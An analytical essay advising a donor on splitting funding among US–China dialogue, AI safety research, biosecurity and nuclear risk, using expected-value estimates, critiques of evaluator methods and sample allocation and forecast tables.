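A donor with $10 million could pay for 33 to 100 dialogue sessions, which is probably more than the field could organise well in a year. The same money would increase AI safety funding by about 0.5%. The donor therefore has to spread any large commitment to diplomacy over several organisations or years, but could give the full amount to AI safety without noticeably lowering returns across that field. A budget of this size also justifies paying for independent advice.

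A foundation that gives $500 million a year can significantly change a field's total funding. Adding that much to AI safety's $1.85 billion would cut the value of the next dollar by about a fifth, so the foundation should also look for options whose value per dollar is up to a fifth lower than that of its first choice. Its grants can also change what other donors should do. In July, Coefficient increased its 2026 commitment to GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, from $175 million to $1 billion. Both organisations then lowered their funding thresholds, according to *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion*.

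### Expected values and impact multipliers

To use a range of estimates, a donor has to assign a probability to each end. If the favourable and unfavourable cases from the earlier comparison are equally likely, $1 million for US–China dialogue reduces existential risk by about 1 in 790,000 on average. The same amount spent on research on AI deception reduces it by 1 in 117,000. Averaging the denominators instead gives 1 in 5.7 million for dialogue, which wrongly makes it look seven times less effective.

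Nearly all of each average comes from the favourable case, so the ranking depends on how likely that case is. If the favourable case has only a 5% chance for AI research but still has a 50% chance for dialogue, the average for AI research falls to 1 in 990,000 and dialogue is slightly ahead. This method therefore favours whoever gives the most optimistic forecast. A donor can partly correct for this by asking someone with no stake in the grant to choose the probabilities.

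Founders Pledge looks instead for "impact multipliers", features that tend to make one grant much better than others in the same field. In its guide to nuclear philanthropy, it favours neglected strategies, work that influences great powers, and advocacy that redirects government budgets. For example, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations supported work in the early 1990s that helped persuade the US to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons. Founders Pledge assumes that the philanthropists spent $10 million and deserve credit for a tenth of the $5 billion the government spent, which would mean that each dollar they gave moved $50 of government money.

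If they deserve only 1% of the credit, each dollar moved $5. The case is also a famous success, so it is a poor guide to typical advocacy. Multipliers can overlap, for example if a strategy has high leverage only because few people have tried it.

Founders Pledge tried to turn its multipliers into numbers but found the results too uncertain. It had also tried estimating each grant's effect on the value of the whole future, but found this slow and subjective. According to Founders Pledge's *How we use Elo ratings to evaluate long-term funding opportunities*, its researchers now compare charities in pairs, use the multipliers to pick a winner, and update the charities' ratings as in chess. A 200-point lead is meant to indicate that a charity is ten times as effective as the other.

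Pairwise comparisons are quick, and researchers have to explain each result. But a win shows only that one charity is better, not by how much. Under the standard chess rating formula, if two charities start level and one wins nine comparisons in a row, it leads by just over 200 points, even if it is only 5% better. The ratings are therefore useful for making a shortlist, but a donor shouldn't divide a budget in proportion to them.

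### Worldviews and cross-cause models

Coefficient Giving divides large budgets among four worldviews, which respectively prioritise global health, catastrophic risks, scientific progress and animals. It argues that people with different values may have no common scale for comparing, say, animal suffering with the survival of humanity, so it funds the worldviews according to how credible each one seems. It thinks it can make sense for smaller donors to focus on one area.

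This doesn't settle the choice between peace and AI safety, because both can belong to the catastrophic-risk worldview. People who disagree about whether rivalry makes AI dangerous mostly disagree about facts, to which a donor can assign probabilities. In *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, Sempere (2023) suggests estimating the relative value of projects and moving money until the last dollar spent in each area and each year does the same amount of good. That method is better here, but it still depends on the weak estimates that made splitting the budget attractive.

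Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* describes a more elaborate model, built for its Cross-Cause Fund. Researchers estimate what each fund achieves and score it under several worldviews with different values and attitudes to risk. The model uses six methods to settle disagreements between the worldviews. Each method produces an allocation, and the final split is a weighted average of the six. The model adds money in steps of $2 million and lowers a fund's value after each step.

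Some inputs are rough. In replies to readers, Rethink Priorities said it cuts the estimated value of work outside AI by 40% because AI may transform the world. It based that figure on informal conversations and judgement. Raising the cut to 90% barely increases AI's share, partly because many of the worldviews place less value on long shots. Five of the 14 worldviews, with 30% of the total weight, exclude effects more than 100 years away.

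The model's biggest limitation for this donor is that it includes no general peace fund. Its catastrophic-risk funds cover AI, biosecurity and nuclear weapons, and the researchers warn that small changes in how they divide extinction risk among these three can shift a lot of money. Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund* reports lower confidence in this part of the allocation than in the rest. A dialogue that reduced all three risks would be even harder to include in the model.

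According to Webster in *Cross-Cause Fund*, the recommended split also assumes a budget of $200 million, but the first round distributed just over $700,000. Rethink Priorities defends the larger figure by treating each gift as part of a "megadonor" budget. This is reasonable if many other donors follow the same plan, but otherwise a fund this small could do more expected good by concentrating its money on fewer options.

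### Lives lost in smaller disasters

Donors also disagree about how to count people who don't exist yet. In Wiblin's interview, Beckstead imagines a country that sank into the sea a century ago. Someone with a "person-affecting" view might count mainly the people who drowned. On a "total" view, the loss also includes everyone who would have lived there since.

Preventing a war saves lives even if civilisation would have survived it, so donors who care more about people alive today have another reason to fund peace. Pandemic defence has the same advantage. The table shows how many people alive today each $1 million would save on average, under the favourable assumptions used earlier.

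| Grant | Lives saved by preventing extinction | Lives saved by preventing smaller disasters |
|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue | 19,500 | 500 |
| Coefficient's biosecurity plan | 133,000 | 200 |
| Research on AI deception | 136,000 | 0 |

The middle column multiplies each reduction in existential risk by 8 billion people, which assumes that every existential catastrophe would kill everyone. The 500 comes from the earlier example of a war with 10 million deaths. The 200 assumes a 20% chance of a pandemic that kills 20 million people and a $1 billion plan that prevents a twentieth of those deaths. The zero is a simplification that understates the benefit of AI research, since deceptive systems could also cause smaller disasters.

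A donor who cares only about people alive today therefore still wouldn't put peace first, because most of the lives saved come from preventing extinction. The ranking changes if the donor also distrusts the extinction estimates. If they are all 1,000 times too high, dialogue saves about 520 people, the biosecurity plan 333 and AI research 136. Dialogue overtakes AI research once the estimates are about 230 times too high.

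The deadlier a great-power war would be, the smaller the error in the extinction estimates needed to change the ranking. Founders Pledge cites an estimate that a nuclear war between India and Pakistan could starve more than 250 million people, though other scientists dispute this. If a great-power war killed that many, dialogue would rank above AI research if the extinction estimates were more than about nine times too high. But a donor this sceptical about extinction should also compare dialogue with proven health charities.

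### Ten million dollars under three sets of beliefs

The table divides $10 million over three years, with amounts in millions of dollars. The amounts are judgements, and moving $0.5 million between neighbouring lines would be just as easy to defend.

| Grant | Most risk comes from AI regardless of rivalry | Rivalry drives most risk | Deep uncertainty | Reason for the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research without good benchmarks | 5 | 0 | 2 | Companies can already do well-measured research cheaply |
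| AI grantmakers and outside testers | 4 | 1 | 1.5 | Too few people can check projects; tests may also convince governments |
| Research on verifying AI agreements | 0 | 2.5 | 1 | Rivals won't accept costly limits that they can't check |
| US–China talks on AI incidents | 0 | 2 | 1 | The new official channel needs rules and practice |
| General US–China dialogue | 0 | 2.5 | 0.75 | It could reduce several risks, but its success rate is unknown |
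| Control of nuclear escalation | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | Funders have neglected it, and it could save many lives |
| Advocacy for respirators and clean air | 0 | 0 | 2 | Both work against many pathogens and rarely backfire |
| Study of past dialogues | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | A list that includes failures would improve later decisions |
| Reserve | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | The donor can expand whatever works |

If most risk comes from AI regardless of rivalry, the donor should concentrate on AI safety. Suppose great-power war accounts for only 0.1 percentage points of existential risk and AI accounts for ten. To match AI safety funding, a $2 million series of talks would need about a 39% chance of making war one percentage point less likely, which no organiser could credibly promise. The donor should give most of the AI money in the first year, before the field becomes more crowded.

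Some of that AI money could go to politics. *Stop donating to AI safety research* argues that research charities have plenty of money while political advocacy groups don't, and that donors should switch even if they lose a tax deduction. For an American who deducts gifts at a 37% rate, a political gift has to do about 1.6 times as much good per dollar received as a charitable gift to make up for the lost deduction.

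If rivalry drives most risk, it might account for eight percentage points. If talks cut all of that risk by the same proportion as the chance of war, a series would need only about a one-in-210 chance of success. Even then, talks get less than half the money in the table. Together, the two dialogue lines add $1.5 million a year to a field with at most $4 million. By the formula above, the first dollar must therefore be about 1.4 times as good as the alternatives, or 2.5 times as good if the field has only $1 million.

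A donor who is unsure which of these two beliefs is right should average the percentage points that war and rivalry account for, not the first two columns. With equal confidence in each belief, that average is about four points, and talks need about a one-in-105 chance of success. The donor should compare that threshold with the best estimate for an actual series of talks and fund whichever option comes out ahead, within the limits of what grantees can use.

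The third column is for a donor who can't defend any of these probabilities. It borrows what Founders Pledge calls "robust diversification", which combines projects that are unlikely to fail for the same reason and favours those that still help in the worst scenarios. For instance, talks and verification research could both fail if governments stop cooperating, but respirators would still work. A donor who maximises expected value might reject this column, but it makes sense for someone who expects to learn from the grants and move the money later.

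### Review dates and forecasts

A donor who starts in January 2027 could review the grants in July 2027, after many Anthropic employees can sell shares, and again in January 2028 and January 2029. If the donor writes down forecasts before making the grants, it will be harder to reinterpret disappointing results as success. The probabilities below are illustrative.

| Forecast | Probability | If it happens | If it doesn't |
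|---|---|---|---|
| Officials in both countries ask the dialogue for a briefing by January 2028 | 40% | Expand it from the reserve | End it after the current series |
| Philanthropy for AI safety exceeds $3.7 billion in 2027 | 25% | Move later AI money to neglected niches or diplomacy | Keep the AI share |
| The US–China incident channel has staff and has held an exercise by January 2028 | 35% | Fund more detailed rules and verification | Cut the line unless officials still want help |
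| The study finds that at least 1 in 100 serious dialogues made a large difference | 20% | Move money towards peace | Cut general dialogue, and end it if the rate is below 1 in 1,000 |
| A major AI company adopts a method or test from the grants by January 2029 | 30% | Expand similar work | Move money to other AI grantees, or to biosecurity |
| The US government orders a million reusable respirators by January 2029 | 10% | Move money to storage and delivery plans | Buy respirators directly for a few vital sites |

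The donor should also decide how much each result would change the estimates. Suppose a dialogue has a 30% chance of good access to both governments. Officials on both sides would ask for a briefing 80% of the time if access is good and 20% of the time if it is poor. The chance of good access then rises to 63% if they ask and falls to about 10% if they don't.

Forecasts of war help the donor track the size of the problem. If the estimated chance of nuclear war rose from about 1% a year to 3%, the donor would have reason to think the problem had roughly tripled. But the tension behind the increase might also make officials less willing to talk, so before adding money, the donor should ask grantees whether they still have access to officials.

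Grantees need warning before a donor moves money elsewhere. MacArthur had provided about $15 million of the $47 million that philanthropists gave to nuclear security each year, so its departure threatened many organisations, even though it spent $30 million on final grants. A donor who supplies a third of a small dialogue's budget could cause similar damage. That donor should keep enough in reserve to pay for a final session and give the organisers time to find another funder.
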